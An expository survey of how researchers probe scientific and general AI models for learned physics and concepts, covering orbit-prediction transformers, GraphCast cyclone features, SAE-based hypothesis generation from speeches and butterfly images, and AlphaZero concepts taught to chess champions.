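Physicists often know the laws that produced a model's training data, so they can check their findings against those laws, whereas linguists who look inside a language model have no agreed theory of grammar to check against. Planetary motion is the classic case. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which made it possible to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also gives the strength of the sun's pull on a planet, which the ellipses alone do not. A network trained on orbits might predict them as Kepler did without learning anything like Newton's law, and researchers can test whether it has learned the law.

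### A model that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They wrote each system as a sequence of positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide.

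The model accurately predicted the motion of planets in new solar systems. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet had not moved, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, together called the state, determine how they will move. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics would rely on the state when learning a new task from a few examples. They created 100 small tasks in which the right answer was a weighted sum of the quantities in the state. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each task, training it a little further, and recorded its answers for other orbits. Across the tasks, orbits with similar states should get similar answers. But the model often gave similar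 answers to orbits with very different states, and different answers to orbits with nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues call this method an inductive bias probe. They chose a method that does not examine the model's activations because an ordinary probe does not show which information the model uses.

### The force law that came out

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force of gravity between a planet and its star. Newton's law gives the force as

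$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They first gave the model the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system's planets, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems and fitted a formula to its predictions by symbolic regression, in which a program tries out many short formulas and keeps the ones that fit best. They did this for five random samples of the predictions, which they call galaxies.

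For a planet whose distance from its star varies between 1 and 3 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), Newton's law implies that the force at the nearest point is $3^2 = 9$ times the force at the farthest.

| | Formula for the force | Force at 1 unit ÷ force at 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ | 9 |
| Sample 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ | about 0.4, if $m_2$ is tiny |
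| Sample 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | 1 |
| Sample 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ | 1 |
| Sample 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ | depends on $m_1$, and can be negative |
| Sample 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | 1 |

Three of the formulas do not contain the distance, and the first makes the pull stronger when the planet is farther away. The dependence on mass is also wrong. Doubling $m_1$ should double the force, but the force in the second formula never varies by more than a factor of 1.9.

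Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model and the same test set. If the model's predictions follow no simple law, symbolic regression will return whichever odd formula fits each sample. The model's failure to recover Newton's law is much better established. When the researchers replaced the model with a simple predictor that was given the true state and averaged the two most similar examples, the same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

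A heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same path around a star, so the task could seem unfair, because a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its own mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance changed within a system. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formula from that model was $m_1/e^r$, which gives a force that weakens with distance but is still wrong.

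Experiments with the board game Othello offer a clue to what predictive models learn instead of a physical law. Researchers took a model that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The model had kept the information it needed to predict the next move and lost some of the rest. A model trained on orbits may likewise need only enough information to predict the next positions.

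### Networks with physics built in

Earlier research had recovered laws from networks by designing them so that one part had to compute the force. Miles Cranmer and colleagues developed the method in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). They used graph networks, which treat objects as points and apply a small neural network to each pair of connected points. After training, they fitted short equations to the small networks and recovered known force laws. They also applied the method to a simulation of dark matter and obtained a new formula for its concentration.

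Pablo Lemos, Cranmer and others used the approach on real planets in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions of the sun, the planets and the large moons. In simplified form, it computed the acceleration of body $i$ as

$$a_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j \neq i} F(m_i, m_j, r_{ij})$$

Here $F$ is a neural network, and $r_{ij}$ is the position of body $j$ relative to body $i$. Symbolic regression on $F$ gave a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. Fitting the network first made the search practical, because searching for equations directly in the raw trajectories would have taken far too much computation.

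The built-in structure gives the researchers a place to look, since $F$ is the only part of the network that can represent how one body affects another. It also forces the network to use the same $F$ for every pair, so it cannot have one rule for Jupiter and another for Mars. A transformer has no component that must correspond to a force, and it could learn separate rules of thumb for different kinds of orbit.

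This method requires researchers to know much of the answer already. The equation assumes that bodies act on each other in pairs, that the effects add up, and that acceleration is force divided by mass. These assumptions are much of Newton's mechanics, so only the form of the force remained to be discovered. The method suits fields where scientists know what kind of law to expect but not its exact form. It would be harder to use on a cell, where biologists often do not know which parts interact.

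### Kepler's model and Newton's model

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for a less demanding remedy. They began with the model that Vafa and colleagues had released and found a problem in how it represented position. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training as a random list of numbers, so the model's representations of neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of distant ones. Linear probes showed that training had only partly corrected this. The best direction for a coordinate explained 86% of its variation, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate position for the planet, the model cannot accurately compute its distance from the sun, let alone the force.

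They therefore gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not compound. These models predicted accurately, but the version given 100 past positions still did not represent force precisely. Probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. When the researchers limited the model to the last two positions, the values were about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. They describe the model as Keplerian when its memory is long and Newtonian when it is short.

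The short-memory result is less surprising than it sounds, because two successive positions show where the planet is and roughly how fast it is moving, and the model also needs something equivalent to the acceleration to predict the next position accurately. The simulation was also simpler than Vafa's because the sun's mass was the same in every system. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the probe did not test whether the model had learned the role of mass. The researchers acknowledge that probing does not produce an equation.

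### Storms inside a weather model

Weather models are harder to test because the atmosphere has far more variables than an orbit, although physicists know many of its governing equations. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts the global weather six hours ahead and repeats the step to make longer forecasts. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) trained SAEs on GraphCast's activations and found features for tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air), rainfall patterns and the heating of deserts. The best cyclone feature had an $F_1$ score of 0.48 against maps of real cyclones, while the best single neuron scored 0.01.

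Two features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives as an input nor predicts. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from the weather, but note that this is only a correlation. When they trained an SAE on a version of GraphCast with random weights, its features also had daily and seasonal rhythms, because the weather data have them. Sea ice is seasonal too, so the shared cycle could explain the correlation. A better test would be to check whether the features respond to years with unusually little ice. Some other features reflected the grid on which GraphCast computes and had little to do with the weather.

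MacMillan and Ouellette then steered the cyclone feature during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. They multiplied the feature by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step. Larger numbers produced stronger storms. At the highest setting the storm grew out of control, but at the others it kept roughly its normal path and died out over land.

They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. In a hurricane, the inward push from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air:

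$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

Here $v$ is the wind speed around the eye, $r$ is the distance from the eye, $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ is gravity, and $f$ describes the effect of the Earth's rotation. If the wind is 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the eye, then at Ida's latitude a 10% faster wind requires the pressure surface to slope about 20% more steeply. At moderate settings, GraphCast changed both in the right proportion, whereas a crude intervention might speed up the wind and leave the pressure unchanged. GraphCast's forecasts also largely conserved mass.

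This is the best evidence in these studies that steering a scientific model can have physically sensible effects, but it does not establish that the feature itself contains the physics of a hurricane. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the later layers may have corrected an inconsistent change, since they were trained on data in which wind and pressure always match. Either way, the model as a whole has learned how wind and pressure are related.

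The features depend partly on which SAE is used. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs on the same layer with different random starting points and compared them with records of 205 cyclones. The best feature's typical overlap with the storms ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the SAEs, and in one SAE the feature that best located the storms was not the one that best matched their pressure pattern. But in all five, several features carried information about a storm, and a smaller group covered both its position and its pressure.

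Liu and colleagues also compared each layer's best cyclone feature with the storm's present position and its position six hours later. From about the middle of the network onwards, the feature matched the later position better. This suggests that GraphCast moves the storm forward at about that point, although the researchers stress that they measured how well the features match the storm's position, not whether the model uses them.

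Other groups are testing different tools. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026), by Cheon, replaces the SAE's ReLU with a separate learned curve for each feature and applies the modified SAE to a weather model called SONNY. About 95% of the resulting features were active at least sometimes, so little of the SAE's capacity is wasted, but this doesn't show that the features are meaningful. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) presents a tool for visually exploring a model's activations and notes that researchers have not yet applied such methods extensively to weather.

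The main features these groups describe correspond to phenomena meteorologists already knew about. MacMillan and Ouellette hope that tracing how features interact will reveal unknown physical processes, but for now this is a proposal.

### Steering a model of fluids

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, studied Walrus, a foundation model trained on simulations of fluids, exploding stars, chemical reactions and other systems. They ran it on simulations of two streams of fluid sliding past each other, some with vortices and some with smooth flow, and averaged each group's activations in the last layer before the output. The difference between the averages gave a direction for "vortex" without an SAE. They then added this direction to the activations in new runs, or subtracted it.

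Subtracting the direction removed the vortices. This alone would be weak evidence, because Walrus predicts how the fluid changes at each step, so an intervention that suppressed all changes would also keep an initially smooth flow smooth. But adding the direction produced vortices in a flow that would otherwise have stayed smooth. The researchers found similar directions for diffusion, which blurred or sharpened the boundary between the fluids, and for speed, which made a vortex form earlier or later.

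The directions also had effects in other systems. In a simulation of colliding gases, the vortex direction added swirls mostly at shock fronts, where a physicist would expect them. In a chemical reaction with no moving fluid, it turned drifting spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues take this as a sign that Walrus has learned an abstract idea of rotation. But vorticity is a property of moving fluid, so the chemical result counts against calling the direction "vorticity". A direction for spiral shapes would explain the effect equally well.

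Some of the results were physically wrong. When the researchers kept the spatial pattern of the vortex direction, subtracting it inverted the pressure field, whereas removing a vortex should flatten it. In a fluid heated from below, both adding and subtracting the direction increased convection. Averaging the direction over space gave more natural results. If the starting flow was far from forming a vortex, the push needed to create one badly distorted the pressure and velocity fields. The researchers judged plausibility mainly by looking at the fields, so this evidence is weaker than the balance checks on the hurricane.

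When steering a model's activations changes its output, a control can rule out the possibility that any large change to the activations would have the same effect. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) describes one for video-generating models. Researchers took cases in which an object rolled left, then steered the activations along a direction that a probe had linked to rolling right. This reversed the motion in some of the videos from every model, while steering along the leftward direction never did.

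### Should the mechanism come from training?

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf argue that researchers cannot simply extract an explanation from a model after training, and that the training itself must encourage the model to organise its knowledge in an explanatory way. They also cite the failures of single-cell models, but they regard the orbit experiment as the starkest evidence. They define a mechanism as a set of entities together with a rule for how they change, which can be reused in many situations. Newton's law is a mechanism that applies unusually widely. They illustrate the difference between explanation and prediction with an old example from philosophy. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow or the shadow from the height, but only the height explains the shadow. Training that rewards only correct predictions does not favour either calculation.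 Posner and colleagues propose "mechanistic world models", which would store knowledge as a library of reusable mechanisms.

Ordinary training sometimes does produce useful structure. Nobody designed GraphCast to be interpretable, yet it has a feature that tracks cyclones, and adjusting that feature changes the forecast cyclones in ways that mostly follow physical laws. MacMillan and Ouellette conclude that scientists may no longer have to choose between small models they can understand and large models that predict well. The orbit experiment is also narrower than Posner and colleagues suggest. Vafa and colleagues showed that one model did not apply Newton's law to new tasks, and Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the trouble to how that model encoded positions. A poor encoding is a reason to train a better model, and does not show that prediction can never lead to a law.

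This reply is convincing for concepts such as cyclones but not yet for laws. In the orbit studies, force appeared clearly only when the researchers restricted what the model could learn, either by giving it a single force function for every pair of bodies or by hiding all but the last two positions. The second restriction is mild because it assumes nothing about gravity, but Liu, Sanborn and colleagues chose it because they knew that Newton's equations need only two positions. A scientist studying an unknown system would not know to do this. Choosing the model with the best long-range predictions would have meant discarding the Newtonian one, because the long-memory model, which represented ellipses, predicted better than the one that represented force.

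## Generating hypotheses from text and image collections

A political scientist with thousands of speeches, or a biologist with thousands of butterfly photographs, can use a general model that someone else has trained to describe the collection. A physicist, by contrast, studies an orbit model because it learned from orbits. The general model turns each document or image into a list of numbers, an SAE turns the numbers into features, and the researcher looks for features that vary with something of interest, such as the speaker's party. The researcher uses these features to measure the collection, so the resulting claims are about the speeches or the butterflies.

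### From headlines to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe a procedure for text called HypotheSAEs. It starts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers used embeddings of 1,536 numbers from an OpenAI model and trained a separate top-k SAE on each collection of texts. Describing one collection takes far fewer features than describing all of language, so the SAEs had 288 features for news headlines and 4,096 for political speeches.

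They then fitted a regression to predict the outcome from the features, with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, and adjusted the penalty until 20 features remained. For each of these, GPT-4o read ten texts in which the feature was strongly active and ten in which it was weakly active, and named a concept that separated them. It did this three times, and the researchers kept the description that best matched the feature.

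The final step tests the descriptions on texts not used in any earlier step. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, reads each text and records whether each concept is present, and a second regression predicts the outcome from these yes-or-no answers. A concept counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.0025, the usual 0.05 divided by the 20 concepts tested.

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods on three text collections. The first contained headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown its visitors different headlines for the same article, and the outcome was which of two headlines drew more clicks. The others were Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and speeches from the United States Congress of 2005 to 2007, labelled by party. Among the comparison methods, BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, NLParam trains a small network to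 predict the outcome and has a language model name its neurons, and HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses.

| Method | Significant on headlines (of 20) | On reviews (of 20) | On speeches (of 20) | Total (of 60) | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
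| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

The count favors varied concepts, because a concept that repeats another adds little to a shared regression. The methods differ less in predictive accuracy. On the speeches, the concepts from HypotheSAEs had an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.68 for HypoGeniC. HypoGeniC did slightly better on the reviews, but some of its best hypotheses, such as that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", almost restate the star rating.

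Movva and colleagues also tested HypotheSAEs on a problem with known answers. They marked the Wikipedia articles that belonged to any of five categories and checked whether the method could recover the categories from the marks alone. It found two of them, episodes of *The Simpsons* and Atlantic hurricanes. Its descriptions of the other three were related but too broad or too narrow. For example, it described a category of roads across the Northeast as New York State highways.

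### What the hypotheses say about Congress and clicks

Some of the results would be useful to political scientists. Speeches that criticised tax breaks for the wealthy were 44 percentage points less likely than other speeches to come from a Republican. An earlier study by Gentzkow and colleagues listed 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 concepts from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. The concepts are also easier to interpret than the phrases. For example, "oil companies" is a phrase typical of Democrats, but it doesn't show whether they were praising or criticising the companies. The matching concept is criticism of oil companies.

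Other results are less informative about politics. Speeches with the words "I ask unanimous consent" were 30 points more likely to come from a Republican, and speeches about scheduling votes were 17 points more likely. Republicans held the majority in both chambers in those years and ran the proceedings, so these concepts probably reflect who was in charge. A method that looks for anything predictive will find such patterns. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) proposes changing the selection step so that the researcher can name variables to hold constant. In this case, one could be whether the speaker had a leadership post.

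In the Upworthy data, headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked drew more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader drew fewer. Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so the headlines caused the differences in clicks. But two headlines for the same article usually differ in several ways, so here too the data cannot show that surprise was the cause. An editor could test this by writing pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention surprise.

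Social scientists have started using the approach. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) trains the SAE on an outside collection, so the researcher's own data do not shape the features, and adds statistical methods for testing many concepts at once. Slides from NBER, the American economics research organisation, recommend that economists use machine learning to discover what to measure and then analyse it with their usual tools.

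### When the description is wrong

The researcher selects a feature but tests a description of it, and the two may not match. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. Take an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $S$ be the difference in its average between texts that have some property and texts that do not. If $Z$ means that the feature is active and $\hat{Z}$ that the described concept is present, then

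$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Here precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept. Suppose the concept and the feature each occur in 10% of texts, and the outcome differs by 0.30 between texts with and without the feature. If precision and recall are both 0.95, $\delta$ is about 0.06, so the outcome must differ by at least 0.24 between texts with and without the concept. If they are both 0.79, this lower bound falls to about 0.07.

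The second case is closer to practice. For each of the 20 features selected on the reviews, the researchers had GPT-4o write ten descriptions and scored them by $F_1$. The best description of a typical feature scored 0.79 and the worst 0.53. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the test on held-out texts, not the theorem.

The quality of the descriptions strongly affected the results of that test. The best descriptions together explained 76% of the variation in star ratings, and the worst explained 61%. The better description of one feature, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", explained 10% of the variation by itself. A worse description of the same feature, that the restaurant tried to respond to a complaint, explained a statistically insignificant 0.3%, so a researcher who had only that description would have missed the pattern.

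Descriptions also tend to be too narrow, because the texts that activate a feature most strongly often share something more specific than the feature. The researchers warn that, on Wikipedia, a feature for European leaders could be labelled "articles about Napoleon". They sampled from a wider range of activations for Wikipedia, but how wide to go is a judgement call that depends on how much detail the researcher wants.

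*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses SAE features to find signs of AI-written text, describes another common check on feature descriptions. A language model that sees only the description predicts where the feature will be active in new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. When Movva and colleagues chose descriptions by a similar correlation instead of $F_1$, the hypotheses were no better or worse. Neither measure tests whether GPT-4o-mini labels the held-out texts correctly, so a person would have to check a sample of the labels.

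### Known and unknown concepts

While Movva and colleagues were getting these results, other researchers found that SAEs did worse than simple methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues used activations from the model Gemma-2-9B to test classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the raw activations, even when examples were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong. A short list of meaningful features might have helped in these conditions.

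Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on a smaller Gemma model. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model whether the concept was present. For steering, where the goal was a fluent, relevant response that included a given concept, asking for the concept in the prompt and training the model further on examples both worked better than SAEs. After these studies, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

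Peng and colleagues, several of whom also developed HypotheSAEs, argue that the two sets of results do not conflict. In the studies where SAEs did worse than baselines, the researcher supplied the concept, and the task was to detect it or produce more of it. A logistic regression or a prompt can do this directly. In hypothesis generation, the researcher does not yet know the concept, so there is nothing specific to train a regression on or ask for in a prompt. An SAE provides a list of candidate concepts that is short enough to search but long enough to include useful ones.

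Unreliable features can also help generate hypotheses, because the final test does not use them. A feature that is active on only two thirds of the headlines about protests is a poor protest detector, but it can still suggest that protests matter. Peng and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used SAE features to find what people reward when they rate chatbot responses. The raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. Few researchers would have thought to test for these preferences.

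The distinction explains the published results well, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. BERTopic, NLParam and HypoGeniC also propose concepts that nobody specified, so the case for SAEs depends on how far they outperform these methods, and the main comparison comes from the group that built HypotheSAEs. An SAE also loses some of the information in the embeddings, so it can't discover concepts that depend on that information. On the headlines, a classifier using all the SAE features had an AUROC 0.08 lower than one using the embeddings. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may yet do well with known concepts, and that people who care mostly about steering chatbots have less reason to be persuaded.

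Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer, even if the concept is familiar. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, and the discovery is that it predicts clicks. Finding a concept that nobody has a word for is harder, and a language model that writes short descriptions in ordinary words is poorly suited to it. Some features are also trivial. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the responses of different chatbots and reports, for example, that Grok-4 asks users for more context far more often than GPT-5 does, but its hypotheses also include differences in punctuation and corrupted characters.

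### Recovering withheld concepts from photographs

Researchers cannot check a new discovery against known answers, so Beattie, Stevens and colleagues tested whether an SAE could rediscover concepts withheld from it (*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). They used DINOv3, a general image model trained on unlabelled pictures. The model divides each image into 256 patches and computes an activation for each.

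The researchers first trained SAEs on a standard set of photographs, then tested them on a second set in which annotators had outlined objects such as toilets and people. For each type of object, they looked for the single feature that best predicted which patches contained it. They counted the object type as recovered if that feature's average precision was at least 0.3 out of 1, a lenient standard. A basic SAE recovered 26% of the object types, compared with 8% for principal component analysis and 3% for clustering the patches. An improved SAE recovered 58%. Principal components and clusters compressed the activations reasonably well but seldom matched objects, so good reconstruction does not guarantee meaningful features.

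In the next test, which was closer to scientific use, the researchers trained an SAE on 56,300 photographs of fish and compared its features with outlines of ten body parts in 4,600 other images. It recovered seven of the ten. Parts that took up few patches were much harder to recover, which is a problem for biologists looking for rare traits.

The last test used butterflies of the genus *Heliconius*. Two species, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene*, have evolved such similar wing patterns that it takes an expert to tell them apart. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 butterfly images and ranked each feature by how well it separated three pairs of lookalike subspecies:

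$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\lvert \mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5 \rvert$$

A feature that separates the pair perfectly scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. This ranking needs only the name of each butterfly, not a list of traits. A butterfly expert among the co-authors examined the five highest-ranked features for each pair. In all three pairs, at least three of the top five features, including the highest-ranked one, matched traits that biologists already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing. One feature also revealed an *H. erato* specimen mislabelled as *H. melpomene*.

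These are good results for a method that received no information about wings. The ranking would be more convincing if an expert had judged high-ranked and low-ranked features without knowing which were which. Beattie and colleagues state clearly that they have tested the method but have not yet discovered anything new with it.

### What the model was trained to notice

The choice of image model mattered more than the choice of SAE. When Beattie and colleagues replaced DINOv3 with Perception Encoder, which learned by matching images to captions, the share of recovered objects fell from 58% to 9%, even though the SAE reconstructed the new activations more accurately. An SAE can only find what the model represents, and some forms of representation are easier for it to find than others.

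The problem is clearer in cell biology, because people do not know in advance which concepts to expect. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2024) studied a model that had learned to fill in hidden parts of microscope images of cells. Many of the images showed cells in which experimenters had switched off a gene. A standard method for finding features would mostly pick up differences that occur in all cells, such as the stages of cell division. The researchers therefore rescaled the activations so that directions that vary a lot among untreated cells counted for less. They also replaced the SAE's encoder with a procedure that picks the few best-matching features, subtracts them and repeats the search on the remainder. With the rescaling, 341 of this method's 8,192 features were almost never active, compared with 8,026 in a top-k SAE.

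The features were nearly as selective for particular gene changes as the best of 964 measurements that experts designed by hand for the program CellProfiler. One feature was associated with switching off genes that help cells stick together. In five images, an expert found 31 cells that looked unaffected by the treatment, and the feature's heat map was dark over 27 of them. Such heat maps could help biologists, because separating affected cells from unaffected-looking ones by hand is slow.

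The features kept almost all the information about cell type and strong gene changes but lost much more about subtle ones. Some were hard to name because they responded to the empty space around cells, which grows when a treatment leaves fewer or smaller cells. A probe on the model's activations also correctly identified which of 272 experimental batches an image came from 88% of the time, much as a network trained on X-rays learned to recognise the hospital they came from. A biologist looking for features that separate two treatments could therefore find one that reflects a difference between batches run on different days.

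Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, compared two models of galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope. Zoobot learned from Galaxy Zoo volunteers' answers to a fixed series of questions about each galaxy's shape. The other learned without labels, by reconstructing galaxy images with 90% of each image hidden. Wu and Walmsley extracted features from both models with SAEs and with principal component analysis, and measured how strongly each feature correlated with its closest Galaxy Zoo label.

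| Model and method | Average correlation, top 5 features | Average correlation, top 64 features |
|---|---|---|
| Zoobot, principal components | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Zoobot, SAE | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Unlabelled model, principal components | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Unlabelled model, SAE | 0.59 | 0.52 |

For Zoobot, the first few principal components match the volunteers' main categories, but later ones match little. The SAE features stay meaningful further down the ranking. Some of them represent things the volunteers weren't asked about, such as dust lanes in edge-on galaxies and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. Correlation with existing labels does not capture the value of these features, so it is a better measure of reliability than of discovery.

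The unlabelled model's higher scores are misleading. Its features respond mainly to imaging faults, such as overexposed stars and stray reflections, and they correlate well with Galaxy Zoo because its volunteers can also report faults. Wu and Walmsley suspect that the training task is the cause, since a model that has to reconstruct every part of an image must reproduce the faults too. They hope that SAEs will find rare objects among the billions of galaxies that telescopes are about to photograph. The fish study suggests that this will be difficult, because the SAE was worst at recovering the body parts that took up the fewest patches.

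## Teaching human experts what a stronger model knows

The butterfly expert who examined Beattie and colleagues' features recognised many of them as traits that biologists already use. It is harder to show that a model can teach an expert something no person knew before. Chess is a good test, because programs have long played better than any person and a strong program can judge any move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released as a preprint in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach new chess ideas to four of the world's best players.

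AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and estimates how good each move is and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore continuations many moves deep. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues used probes to find many human chess concepts in the network, although it was never trained on human games. But a probe needs labelled examples, and people can't label examples of a concept that no player has thought of.

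### Concepts from good and bad continuations

Schut and colleagues took their labels from AlphaZero's search. For each position, the search yields a best continuation and several worse ones. If the best continuation follows a plan, some direction in the activations should be stronger along it than along a worse one. They looked for that direction, a vector $v$, by solving

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every move } t$$

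Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are a layer's activations after $t$ moves of the better and worse continuations. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries pushes most of them to zero, as the sparsity penalty does in an SAE. A vector of zeros would satisfy every condition as written, so in practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin.

Suppose the margin is 1 and the layer has two neurons. The better continuation gives activations (3, 1) and then (5, 4), and the worse one gives (1, 2) and then (1, 1). The differences are (2, −1) and (4, 3), and the vector with the smallest L1 norm that meets both conditions is (0.5, 0). The concept depends only on the first neuron, because the second does not consistently favour the better continuation.

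A plan can also work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, which reverses the inequality. The researchers added conditions from worse continuations that branch off later, and ignored pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally. They also started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. Choosing these positions favours ideas that the program learned late in training.

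### Filtering for ideas that are useful and new

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether a weaker network could learn from them. For each concept, they collected positions, called prototypes, in which AlphaZero's best continuation satisfied the concept's conditions. The weaker network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on others.

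This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the concepts that Schut and colleagues show, the student needed only 50 passes through a small set of prototypes to reach a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The student trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes probably taught some general skill along with the specific concept.

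The other filter compared each concept with human play. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main directions of each set of activations. They then rebuilt the concept vector from $k$ directions of each set:

$$\text{novelty} = (\text{error using human games}) - (\text{error using AlphaZero's games})$$

They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

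Under this definition, a concept is novel if its vector fits the positions AlphaZero reaches better than it fits those grandmasters reach. A grandmaster may still have had the idea, and a program that played strange, bad moves would also reach unusual positions. The better evidence of novelty is that very strong players failed to find the moves.

### Testing the grandmasters

All four participants had held a world championship title. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1 they looked for the best continuation, in phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and in phase 3 they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between phases 1 and 3 at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

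| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, apparently because they divided both scores by 16. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

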